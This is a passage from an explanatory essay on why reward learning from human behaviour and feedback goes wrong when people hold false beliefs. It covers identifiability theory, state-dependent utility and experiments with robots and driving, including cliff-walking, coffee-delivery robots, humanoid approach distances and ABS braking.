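Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it cannot deduce from observation. One example is "People usually dislike being injured." We rely on such assumptions whenever we judge each other's motives. Our judgements often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share many of these assumptions.

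Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Both explanations fit her action, though they give her opposite beliefs and values. In practice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. They agree that this would show which explanation is right, but only because we already assume so much about how people work.

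### Counting the unknowns

Economists make the stronger assumption that people maximize expected reward, apart from the random variation that the softmax rule allows. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. Rawat and Rust use a counting argument to show that the assumption is still not enough to separate beliefs from values. With β = 1, the choice probabilities determine only the differences in Q between the actions in each state.

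With |S| states and |A| actions, behaviour provides |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count the same number of unknown rewards, plus |S|²|A| believed transition probabilities and the discount factor γ. With 10 states and 3 actions, that makes 321 unknowns and only 20 observed numbers. Each set of transition probabilities must add up to 1, which reduces the unknowns to 291. Recording more trips makes the estimates of the 20 numbers more precise but doesn't provide any new ones.

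Assuming that the beliefs are known removes most of the unknowns. Suppose the designers know γ, the person's internal dynamics, and the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. They then have 20 unknown rewards to recover from 20 observed numbers. The anchor's reward and the choice probabilities determine the anchor's Q, and the observed differences then give Q for every other action. Each action's reward is its Q minus the discounted value that the person expects afterwards.

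This gives a unique answer, which may be wrong. If the designers use the real dynamics in place of the driver's beliefs, they get a unique reward that contains her error. Rawat and Rust similarly warn that if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Setting r(s, a) = log P(a | s) fits any behaviour perfectly. This is a softer version of the made-up reward above, in which people want whatever they often do.

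Designers can also assume they know the rewards and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example is a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025). The state is the score, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 if the server wins the game and 0 otherwise. Since servers presumably want to win, their choices show how they think each direction affects their chances. Anderson and colleagues argue that the professionals' suboptimal play comes from distorted beliefs.

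Knowing the rewards was not enough to infer the beliefs, because believed probabilities usually far outnumber the observed choices. The researchers also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. If the assumption about rewards is wrong, the inferred beliefs will be wrong too. For example, a tennis player who avoids wide serves because they hurt his shoulder would seem to underestimate how likely they are to succeed.

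### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists met this problem decades earlier, when they were trying to measure beliefs. In 1954 Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational choice under which a person acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Her bets reveal her probabilities only if a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens, and the axioms do not guarantee that. Suppose she is indifferent between winning £100 if it rains and winning £100 if it stays dry. It follows that she thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance only if £100 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry.

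Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives an example in which money is clearly not worth the same in every outcome. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious neurological condition, has paralysed a man, who may or may not recover within a year. His wife would value extra money more if he recovered. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 if he recovers and one that pays £100 if he does not. Her indifference is consistent with different beliefs about his chances. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she gives him a 50 per cent chance of recovering. If it is worth twice as much when he recovers, she gives him only one chance in three, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

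Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, puts the point in one line. Let f(s) be the prize that a bet f pays in state s, u its utility, and p(s) the person's probability for that state. For any other probabilities q(s) that are all above zero,

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] u(f(s))

The right-hand side is the expected utility of someone who believes q and whose utility in each state is p(s)/q(s) times the original person's. She ranks every possible bet exactly as the original person does, so a complete record of bets is compatible with any beliefs that give every state a nonzero probability. Savage conceded in a letter to the game theorist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

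Later theorists tried to separate beliefs from values by adding information that ordinary bets leave out. Drèze (1987), in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*, considered people who can influence the event in question. If someone can make an accident less likely, the effort she puts into preventing it shows how much she minds accidents. Some decision theorists came to think that beliefs could be recovered from choices only in such cases. Baccelli disagrees and argues that some alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to the problem and can reveal beliefs even when people cannot influence the event. In another paper, Baccelli argues that influence is not, in general, enough to recover beliefs either.

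Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplemented actual choices with choices under hypothetical probabilities. If a person says what she would choose supposing the risk were one in ten, the probability is given, so we can learn about her utilities from her choice. We can then learn about her beliefs from her actual choices. However, *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) reports that this system does not guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical one, whereas a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

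Tsakas's solution uses a second uncertain event, a proxy. Suppose the sick man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. A researcher offers her bets on which one he got that pay out only if he recovers. If he recovers, she does not care which one he got, so money is worth the same to her either way, and her bets reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovered. The researcher then offers similar bets that pay out only if he stays paralysed.

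Say she thinks it 60 per cent likely that he had the drug if he recovers, and 40 per cent likely if he does not. He had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug overall, so her probability of recovery, x, must satisfy 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 40 per cent chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also her belief about his chances without the trial. Tsakas still has to assume that, given the outcome, she does not care which treatment he had. That is much easier to accept than the assumption that her husband's health makes no difference to what money is worth to her.

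### How little extra information can be enough

The negative results rule out inferring values from behaviour without assumptions, but modest assumptions can help a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will let a system learn the rest from data.

A few well-chosen observations can separate the driver's beliefs from her values. Suppose the designers know β and the travel times, but not how likely she thinks an accident is (p̃), how much she minds one (L), or how much she dislikes the bridge itself (D). She counts the shortcut as 10 + D + p̃L minutes, and her present trips show only that D + p̃L = 20. If she trusts a guardrail to remove the risk and now counts the shortcut as 10 minutes, then D = 0. Suppose the council instead makes a repair that leaves a 5 per cent risk, and she accepts that figure.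 If she then takes the shortcut on about 52 per cent of days, the designers can infer that she counts it as 15 minutes. Since D = 0, L must be 100, and her original belief was 20 per cent.

The designers have to know what level of risk she believes remains after the repair. If they know only that she thinks the repair halved the risk, they learn that p̃L = 20 but still can't tell the three drivers in the table apart. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. To apply it to someone with false beliefs, the designers would likewise need to know what dynamics she believes each environment has.

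Designers can also learn a person's beliefs from tasks with known goals, such as tennis, and then use those beliefs to interpret her choices elsewhere, provided that she believes the same things in both places. Or they can ask her what she believes. If the driver says "20 per cent", and she is honest and good with percentages, designers can work out from her trips that L = 100.

Designers do not always need to separate beliefs from values. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are reliable even when the reward is not identifiable. Predicting how the drivers would respond to slower traffic is a simple example.

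### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how the person chooses, and that model may be wrong. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she wanted a walk. They also describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may think it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences.

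Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she was rational apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring enough to do the task. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting point, because it now attributed the whole sequence to random error. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring, but this was possible only because its designers had included the correct explanation among those it could consider.

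Designers also can't rely on picking the model that predicts best, because it may be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model with the right goal but small mistakes about how she pursues it could easily do worse. Similarly, a crude penalty for crossing the bridge might predict the driver's trips better than a model that includes her false belief but gets its size slightly wrong.

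A new situation will often show which model is wrong. If a quick way to reach the goal appears, the model in which she enjoys boring work will wrongly predict that she carries on. But new situations do not always reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or thinks he would inevitably start again. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. They conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from hypothetical situations. Because we know something about addiction, we can judge that he may not value smoking.

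Steinhardt and Evans mention the possibility of relying more on choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. They add that it is still difficult to turn this idea into a workable and safe algorithm. The approach would also depend on how people use the extra time. The driver could think about the bridge all week and still take the detour if she never looked up the accident records.

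## Robots: experiments on what false beliefs do to feedback

The driver and her bridge are a made-up example, and most of the evidence so far is proofs and simulations. These show what happens to a learned reward if people's choices follow their false beliefs. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's choices do follow their false beliefs. They ran a randomized trial with 211 people, which they believe is the first of its kind.

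### The cliff-walking trial

Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie. Each map was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes. The researchers made 20 maps and calculated the best policy for a stable and a slippery version of each. The rewards were −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for falling into a hole. In the stable version, Elfie always goes where she means to. In the slippery version, she has a 1/3 chance of sliding into a hole on any tile next to one. The researchers chose maps on which the best routes for the two versions shared their first three steps and then moved well apart.

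Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, because seeing whether she slipped would have changed their beliefs about the ground partway through the experiment.

Everyone saw pictures of dry grass and of ice and snow, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to grassy or icy maps. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that ran beside the cliffs and on one that kept away from them. They also drew their own route. The ratings and the drawn route gave the researchers a baseline for each person.

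Participants were then randomly split a second time. Half read "Relax: Stable Ground!" and were told that cliff edges were completely safe. The other half read "BE CAREFUL!" and were told that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone's aim was to reach the cookie without falling. Participants again rated the risk of slipping, then played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each.

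In the comparison game, participants chose between two routes, one based on the best policy for stable ground and the other on the best policy for slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it. In the intervention game, they could place up to five obstacles. Elfie followed her original plan up to the obstacle and replanned from there, as a robot might after someone stopped it. The researchers scored all three games by how closely the resulting routes matched the best route for slippery ground rather than the one for stable ground, so a higher score means more cautious feedback.

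### How much of the effect went through belief

Shaheen and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to split the instruction's effect on feedback into an indirect effect, which works through the belief about slipping, and a direct effect, which does not. They first estimated how far the instruction moved people's slip ratings. They then estimated how much more cautious feedback became as the rating rose, among people who read the same instruction. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, and subtracting that from the total effect gives the direct effect.

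The table compares the safe instruction with the danger instruction, in standard deviations.

| Maps | Change in slip rating | Change in caution per unit of slip rating | Effect through belief (95% interval) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.33 | 0.45 | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.48 |
| Ice | −0.92 | 0.36 | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) | −0.66 |

Averaged over both kinds of map, the effect through belief was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.28. Adding the direct effect gives a total of about one standard deviation on either kind of map, a large change for a few lines of text. Belief accounts for a little over half of the total on grass and about a third on ice.

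Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, and they argue that designers could not avoid the problem by switching, for example, from comparisons to corrections. They are probably right, but the trial was too small to show that the effects are equal. The interval for the difference between grass and ice runs from −0.64 to 0.10, so that difference could also be considerable.

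The evidence is strongest for the effect of the instructions, because participants were randomly assigned to read different versions. The slip ratings were not randomized. A timid participant might both rate slipping as more likely and mind a fall more, which would make belief look more influential than it was. The baseline answers help correct for such differences but may not remove them.

The direct effect could also have more than one explanation. A single five-point rating is a crude measure of what someone believes about a whole map, so the direct effect may include some of the influence of belief. Participants may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" are still advice on how to act.

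The participants were mostly undergraduates, averaging 20 years old, and 97 per cent had ties to Arizona State University. They had held their beliefs about the ground for a few minutes, and the researchers had made the two instructions as different as they could. A fear held since childhood may be subtler and much harder to change. The trial cannot show how long a false belief would last if people watched a robot at work.

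### From the feedback to a reward

Strictly speaking, nobody in the trial was wrong about the ground, because Elfie never walked on it and the instructions alone defined what it was like. The trial shows that people's feedback depends on what they believe. A mistake would enter a learned reward only if designers interpreted that feedback using different dynamics from those the participants believed. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward, so any claim about what one would contain is an inference from the theory.

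An evaluator who believes, as in the researchers' model, that stable ground is slippery expects to lose about 33 points on each tile beside a hole, a third of the penalty for falling. Designers who assume she knows the ground is stable can't explain her caution with a larger penalty for falling, because Elfie never falls on stable ground. They have to penalize the tiles themselves, by roughly 33 points each if discounting is ignored, which is more than three times the reward for the cookie. A robot trained on this reward would take a long detour to avoid safe ground.

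### What a robot's appearance led people to believe

Evaluators can also be wrong about the robot. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it sensibly cleans everywhere except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this gives the robot a low rating for leaving the room dirty, and a standard method learns the wrong thing from that rating.

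Gong and Zhang designed a method called GeReL to infer the evaluator's reward and her internal dynamics together from her ratings. It assumes that she works out what the robot ought to do, given what she wants and what she thinks its actions lead to, and then rates it by how well its behaviour matches. For a demonstration of n steps,

expected rating = highest rating × [π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

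where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under the softmax policy that she expects. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes two actions to which she would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is 5 × √0.36, or 3.

The algorithm starts with two rough probability distributions, one over possible rewards and one over her possible beliefs. It draws many combinations of the two, calculates the ratings each would produce, and shifts the distributions towards the combinations that best fit the ratings she gave. Statisticians call this variational inference.

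In a simulation, a robot moved around a grid of 49 squares with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated evaluator had the controls mixed up. In one version, she thought "up" moved the robot down and vice versa. If she wants the robot at the top, she will approve when it chooses "down". A method that assumes she knows the controls will infer that she wants it at the bottom.

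Two methods that used the real dynamics learned rewards that pointed the opposite way from the true one, with errors of 26.7 and 23.3 on the researchers' measure of distance. GeReL had the lowest error, 12.2, followed by an adapted version of an earlier method that also estimates beliefs, at 16.4. The results were similar when the evaluator had all four directions wrong. The test favoured GeReL because the simulated evaluator produced her ratings in the way the method assumes.

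Gong and Zhang then tried the method on people. In their scenario, a robot buys coffee and takes it to someone's office. When it rains, the robot can use an umbrella to stay dry, but may then spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, but both groups watched the same seven demonstrations. The researchers had decided that the humanoid was less likely to spill.

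Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. The first was how much more likely the robot was to spill the coffee when it used an umbrella. Answers averaged 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot, the reverse of the true order. The second was how much they cared about the robot getting wet, and answers averaged 3.67 for the humanoid and 2.83 for the wheeled robot. The robot's appearance had therefore affected both participants' beliefs about the risk of spilling and the value they placed on keeping the robot dry.

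GeReL correctly inferred from the ratings that people thought the humanoid more likely to spill and that they cared more about keeping it dry. A version of the method that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. An evaluator who knew the facts would have had little fear of a spill, so this version probably treated any reluctance to see the humanoid use an umbrella as indifference to rain.

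The study is a good demonstration of how the error can arise, but weak evidence that GeReL corrects it in general. Only 12 people in each group gave usable answers, and the difference in beliefs was barely significant (p = 0.047). The main check was whether GeReL ordered the two groups correctly on two questions, which random guessing would do one time in four. Participants also had little information except the robot's looks, so their wrong guesses aren't surprising.

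Gong and Zhang accept that the reward is even less identifiable when the beliefs have to be learned too. They argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result does not rule out GeReL, because they assume they know how the evaluator's beliefs and desires produce her rating. GeReL's starting guesses also favour some answers over others. Gong's later dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (2022), extended the work to pairwise comparisons and tested it on simulated evaluators.

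### Fear and measured risk near real robots

The fears in these experiments concerned an elf and a cup of coffee. People who share a room with a robot have to worry about being hurt themselves, and engineers can measure that risk. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review, explains how the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of a collision. The limits vary by body part, so a robot may move faster where a person can tolerate a harder impact.

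People's sense of danger can differ from such measures. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) asked ten employees of a forklift manufacturer in Hamburg to stand still while a large automated vehicle drove around them. The workers squeezed a trigger harder the more threatened they felt. They went through the same encounters in the factory and in virtual reality, where the vehicle could not hit them.

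The workers felt more threatened in virtual reality. On the closest pass, their total pressure on the trigger over the vehicle's route was 75 per cent higher than in the real encounter. Three workers said they felt less safe in virtual reality although they knew they were in no real danger. Distances also looked shorter and speeds higher through the headset, so the workers may not have held a false belief, and the differences between individuals were large. But a reward trained on trigger presses from the virtual encounters would penalise the same pass much more than one trained on presses from the real encounters.

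In the factory, the closest pass kept to the minimum permissible safety distance, yet most workers rated it unsafe. When they designed their own routes in virtual reality, they preferred the vehicle to pass 1.5 to 2 metres away. This doesn't prove they overestimated the danger, because a permissible distance is not a measured probability of injury. They may also have thought a vehicle of that size should keep further away even if its brakes never fail.

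Speed has a similar effect. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), 56 people worked opposite a virtual robot arm that could not injure them. Their average fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67 on a six-point scale as the arm's speed tripled. The ratings were low throughout and fell as participants completed more trials.

Some fears don't come from experience. *Robots in the City* (2026) quotes a Korean man in his thirties who worried about humanoids because he had seen on YouTube that they move "like a seizure" when they fall. Clips that people choose to share are a poor guide to how often robots fall, though he may be right to keep his distance from a falling one.

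### What a robot would learn from being stopped

A robot could learn from such fears whenever someone stops it. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, measured how close 41 seated people would let a real humanoid robot come. The 1.18-metre-tall robot walked towards them at 0.4 metres per second, and they pressed a button to stop it when it was as close as they found comfortable. With its arms down, they stopped it at an average of 62 cm in a small room and 66 cm in a larger one. With its arms stretched out in front, they stopped it at about 98 cm in both rooms.

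Gao and colleagues measured stopping distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. That distance grew by 31 to 36 cm, but the arms reached 45 cm forward, so the gap between the person and the nearest part of the robot shrank by 9 to 14 cm. The stops are therefore no evidence of exaggerated fear. The researchers caution that their design cannot separate the effect of the arms' length from people's reaction to the posture.

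They suggest that, after further calibration, the risk of being stopped could serve as a reward term for reinforcement learning. They have not trained such a reward, but in theory it would reflect how likely the person thinks a collision is, how much she would mind one, and how much she dislikes having a robot close to her. It would also reflect reaction time and braking, since every half-second of delay brings the robot 20 cm closer. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, any exaggerated fear would count as a dislike of closeness, and the robot would still keep its distance after engineers had fitted better brakes or softer arms.

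Asking people how they feel would not easily separate these causes. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) asked 340 people to imagine themselves in videos of robots. Their ratings of the chance and severity of physical injury correlated at 0.81 with their ratings of feeling nervous, anxious or scared. People who expect harm are usually also uneasy, so their ratings alone don't show whether the unease would go away if they learned the true risk.

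Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, came closer to fitting such a function. In a simulated rescue, 61 people either watched a robot or lay on the platform it used to carry casualties. The researchers calculated a safety score from the robot's measured distance and speed, then raised it to a power ρ chosen to match each person's ratings. The average ρ was 0.97 for bystanders and 0.29 for the people being carried. With these averages, an unadjusted score of 0.5 becomes 0.51 for bystanders and 0.82 for the people being carried, who were therefore more tolerant of a robot at a given distance. They may have thought a collision less likely, or minded closeness less because they expected it, but ρ would be the same either way.

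Gao and colleagues want physical safety to remain a separate, fixed limit that the learned reward cannot override. This limit would protect people who are too bold and let a dangerous robot come close, but it would not correct excessive caution, because a robot that keeps too far away never reaches it. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person can also stop a robot before it takes the action that would have shown her it was safe.

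## Driving: feared risks, real risks and attitudes to risk

People who judge how a self-driving car behaves may be wrong about the road, like the driver who fears the bridge, or about the car itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes about the car in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a system on people's comparisons.) In their example, one clip shows a car driving along the edge of a cliff straight to its destination, and another shows it taking a longer road well away from the edge. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that can only roughly copy the clip may go over the edge, either on the stretch shown or later. An evaluator therefore has to guess how well the car will drive after training, which neither clip shows.

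### Beliefs about the car

Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge each action by what would follow if the car went on to drive as they expect it to. Their formula has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(h preferred to h′) = exp(β A(h)) / (exp(β A(h)) + exp(β A(h′)))

A(h) is the discounted sum of the advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), over the clip. Q and V are defined under the policy that the evaluator imagines the car will follow, not the best possible policy.

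Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a point where the car gains 1 if it drives well and loses 1 if it blunders. An evaluator who thinks the car will blunder 60 per cent of the time values the risky action at −0.2 and prefers the safe one. If the trained car would blunder only 10 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth 0.8, and choosing the safe one gives up that 0.8 on every attempt.

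Dandekar and colleagues also put a limit on how much reward such a mistake can lose. If an evaluator's estimate of Q is wrong by δ for one action in one state, the trained policy's total discounted reward is at most δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy that any evaluator's beliefs could produce from the same clips. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the limit is 100. A tighter version multiplies this limit by the discounted share of time that the car spends in that state, so a share of 1 per cent reduces it to 1. The proof assumes that evaluators never choose at random and that the system learns each state separately. A neural network does not learn states separately, so a mistaken judgement about one cliff could change how it drives near others.

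They tested the idea with simulated evaluators and an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the evaluators made their own assumption about how often. The table gives the average return after training, with the best result for each agent in bold.

| Random moves the evaluator assumed | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
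|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that slipped 10 per cent of the time, which did best with evaluators who thought it never slipped. An agent that never slipped lost more than half its return when its evaluators thought it did. When evaluators were overconfident, clumsy agents learned to walk beside the cliff and often fell off. The researchers trained the policy directly from the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model, so the table shows only the effect on behaviour.

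They then tested whether real people's beliefs about a car affect their choices. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two in each pair covered the same route for the same length of time. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and waited behind it in the other.

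People who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the bad driving would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

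After attention checks and balancing, the analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. This filter may have removed careless answers, but if the videos changed which answers people felt sure about, the filter itself would create a difference between the groups. A crash video may also remind people that driving is dangerous in general. When the researchers asked which skills the car needed to learn, participants who had seen it crash gave more worried answers, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the reminder effect.

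A reward model trained on the more fearful group's comparisons would score overtaking lower. If the car overtakes well, that penalty is an error. The error is likely to grow as training improves the car, because the old comparisons still reflect what people thought of it before.

### Two folk rules of the road

Drivers also follow rules they were taught, such as pumping the brakes in an emergency. This made sense in older cars, where hard braking could lock the wheels and leave the driver unable to steer. Brain on Board's *Pumping the brakes* explains that pressing and releasing the pedal quickly might keep the wheels turning in those cars. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) now do this automatically, much faster than a foot can, so drivers who have them should press hard and keep pressing. *Lay Driver Technique for Crash Avoidance Brake Application* (2014) reports that many driving courses have changed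 their advice accordingly.

Many drivers did not understand the new antilock brakes (ABS). *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2* (Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder, 2001) describes a telephone survey of about 3,500 American households. Only 31 per cent of respondents knew that ABS comes on when the wheels are about to lock, and only about a third knew that a vibrating pedal is normal. A driver who takes the vibration for a fault may release the brake just when she needs it.

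In early crash figures, fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 per cent with ABS, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28 per cent. Misuse by drivers was one suspected cause of the rise. An analysis published in 2000, however, found that ABS seemed to help prevent run-off-road crashes. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3* (Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues, 2003) found that ABS significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement on a test track. The two later studies support ABS but did not test pumping directly. The case against pumping follows from how the brakes work.

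Suppose a system learns from a driver who still pumps her brakes. Its designers know that steady pressure would stop her car sooner, and they assume she knows it too. If the reward can depend on how she uses the pedal, the algorithm can fit her behaviour with a penalty for holding the brake down, and a car trained on this reward would ease off the brake in an emergency. If the reward can depend only on comfort and collisions, the algorithm has to set the penalty for collisions lower than she would. Unlike the fear of the bridge, which made that driver look timid, her fear of locked wheels then makes her look reckless.

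A penalty for locked wheels would be a much better explanation. It fits a driver who pumps the brakes in an old car, and it has no effect in a new one, where the wheels don't lock. But designers can learn this penalty from her trips in the new car only if they know what she thinks the brakes will do.

"Slower is always safer" is a better rule, though it goes too far. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 31 per cent less road to brake from 50 miles an hour than from 60. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson estimated that fatal crashes on a road vary with roughly the fourth power of the average speed, so a 5 per cent cut in average speed would prevent almost a fifth of them. But in 1964 the American researcher David Solomon reported that cars travelling much more slowly than the surrounding traffic crashed more often than cars near the average speed. Later researchers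 attributed much of this to cars that were slowing to turn, so merely driving slowly is probably less dangerous than it appears from Solomon's figures.

A system that copied a driver who believes that slowing down is always safer would learn a good deal of real caution, even if she knew nothing about braking distances. If the reward represented that caution as a fixed penalty for each mile an hour, it would suit her driving in town, where slowing down adds little time and protects pedestrians, but it could make a car join a motorway at 35 miles an hour. A reward based on the chance and severity of a collision would transfer better between these roads, provided that the designers had corrected for her belief.

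### After September 11

Fear of one danger can also push people towards a greater one. After terrorists crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving the same distance was much more likely to kill them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the next twelve months with the pattern of earlier years. He estimated in 2006 that the switch to driving had caused about 1,500 additional deaths on American roads, several times the number who died aboard the four planes.

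Su and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2009. They found that the rise in road deaths was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and argued that stress had made people drive worse. In 2012 Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied that regional differences in how much driving increased best explained the rise in deaths, and that the opportunity to drive, such as the amount of highway, mattered more than distance from New York. The estimate of 1,500 is uncertain because it depends on what would have happened without the attacks, but the reply makes it hard to dismiss the switch to driving as a cause.

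A traveller who has become afraid of flying might drive for twelve hours instead of making a trip by plane that takes five hours door to door. A system that assumes she knows the risks can explain this slower and more dangerous choice only by inferring that she likes driving, or dislikes planes, enough to outweigh the seven extra hours and the added danger. It would then keep planning long drives for her after her fear had faded.

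The dates of her trips would help explain her choice. She flew in August and drove in October, and people rarely come to enjoy seven-hour drives that quickly. A system that pools all her trips loses this evidence. Even the dates don't prove that she overestimated the danger of flying. New security checks also made flying slower and less pleasant, and some people may have known that the risk was small but dreaded that kind of death more than a car crash.

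### A wrong probability or a dislike of risk

Dread of this kind is part of a person's values. A general dislike of risk is different, and it can produce the same behaviour as a false belief. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the car ahead brakes hard, which would cause a driver following closely a loss of 100. The expected loss is 30. A cautious driver might instead plan for the average of the worst 40 per cent of cases. The car ahead brakes hard in three quarters of those, so she plans for a loss of 75. Another driver considers only the plain average but wrongly believes that the car ahead brakes hard 75 per cent of the time. He also plans for a loss of 75, so he keeps the same distance as she does.

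*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) uses a theorem that makes this point much more general. The theorem covers all "coherent" risk measures, a large family of rules for judging uncertain costs that includes averaging the worst cases. Each rule gives the same answer as an ordinary expected cost under altered probabilities, the most pessimistic in some fixed set. The paper's algorithm infers that set from behaviour.

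The two drivers would respond differently if they stood to benefit from the car ahead braking. Suppose someone offers each of them a bet that loses 100 unless the car ahead brakes. The driver with the false belief counts this as a loss of 25. The cautious driver counts it as a loss of 100, because the car never brakes in the worst 40 per cent of cases. She gives more weight to whichever outcome would hurt her, while his belief about how often the car brakes stays the same. In ordinary driving, people hardly ever benefit from the car ahead braking.

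Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The researchers told participants the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After participants had practised for a minute, the algorithm learned from one minute of their driving and predicted the next.

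One participant stayed about six car lengths back. The algorithm inferred that this person acted as if the chance of braking were between 0.5 and 0.85, and it predicted their following distance 22 per cent better than a standard method that used the true probabilities. For a participant who stayed about three lengths back, the algorithm found no distortion and predicted barely better than the standard method.

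The study also shows that the assumption about probabilities can change the learned reward. For one participant, the standard method put a weight of 0.19 on staying behind the other car and 0.23 on not letting the gap grow. When the algorithm could adjust the probabilities, these weights became 0.07 and 0.64. A designer using the standard method would therefore have thought this person cared far more about the first aim and far less about the second than the adjusted weights suggest. For the participant who stayed six lengths back, the main weights changed little, and the standard method's error appeared mostly as poor predictions.

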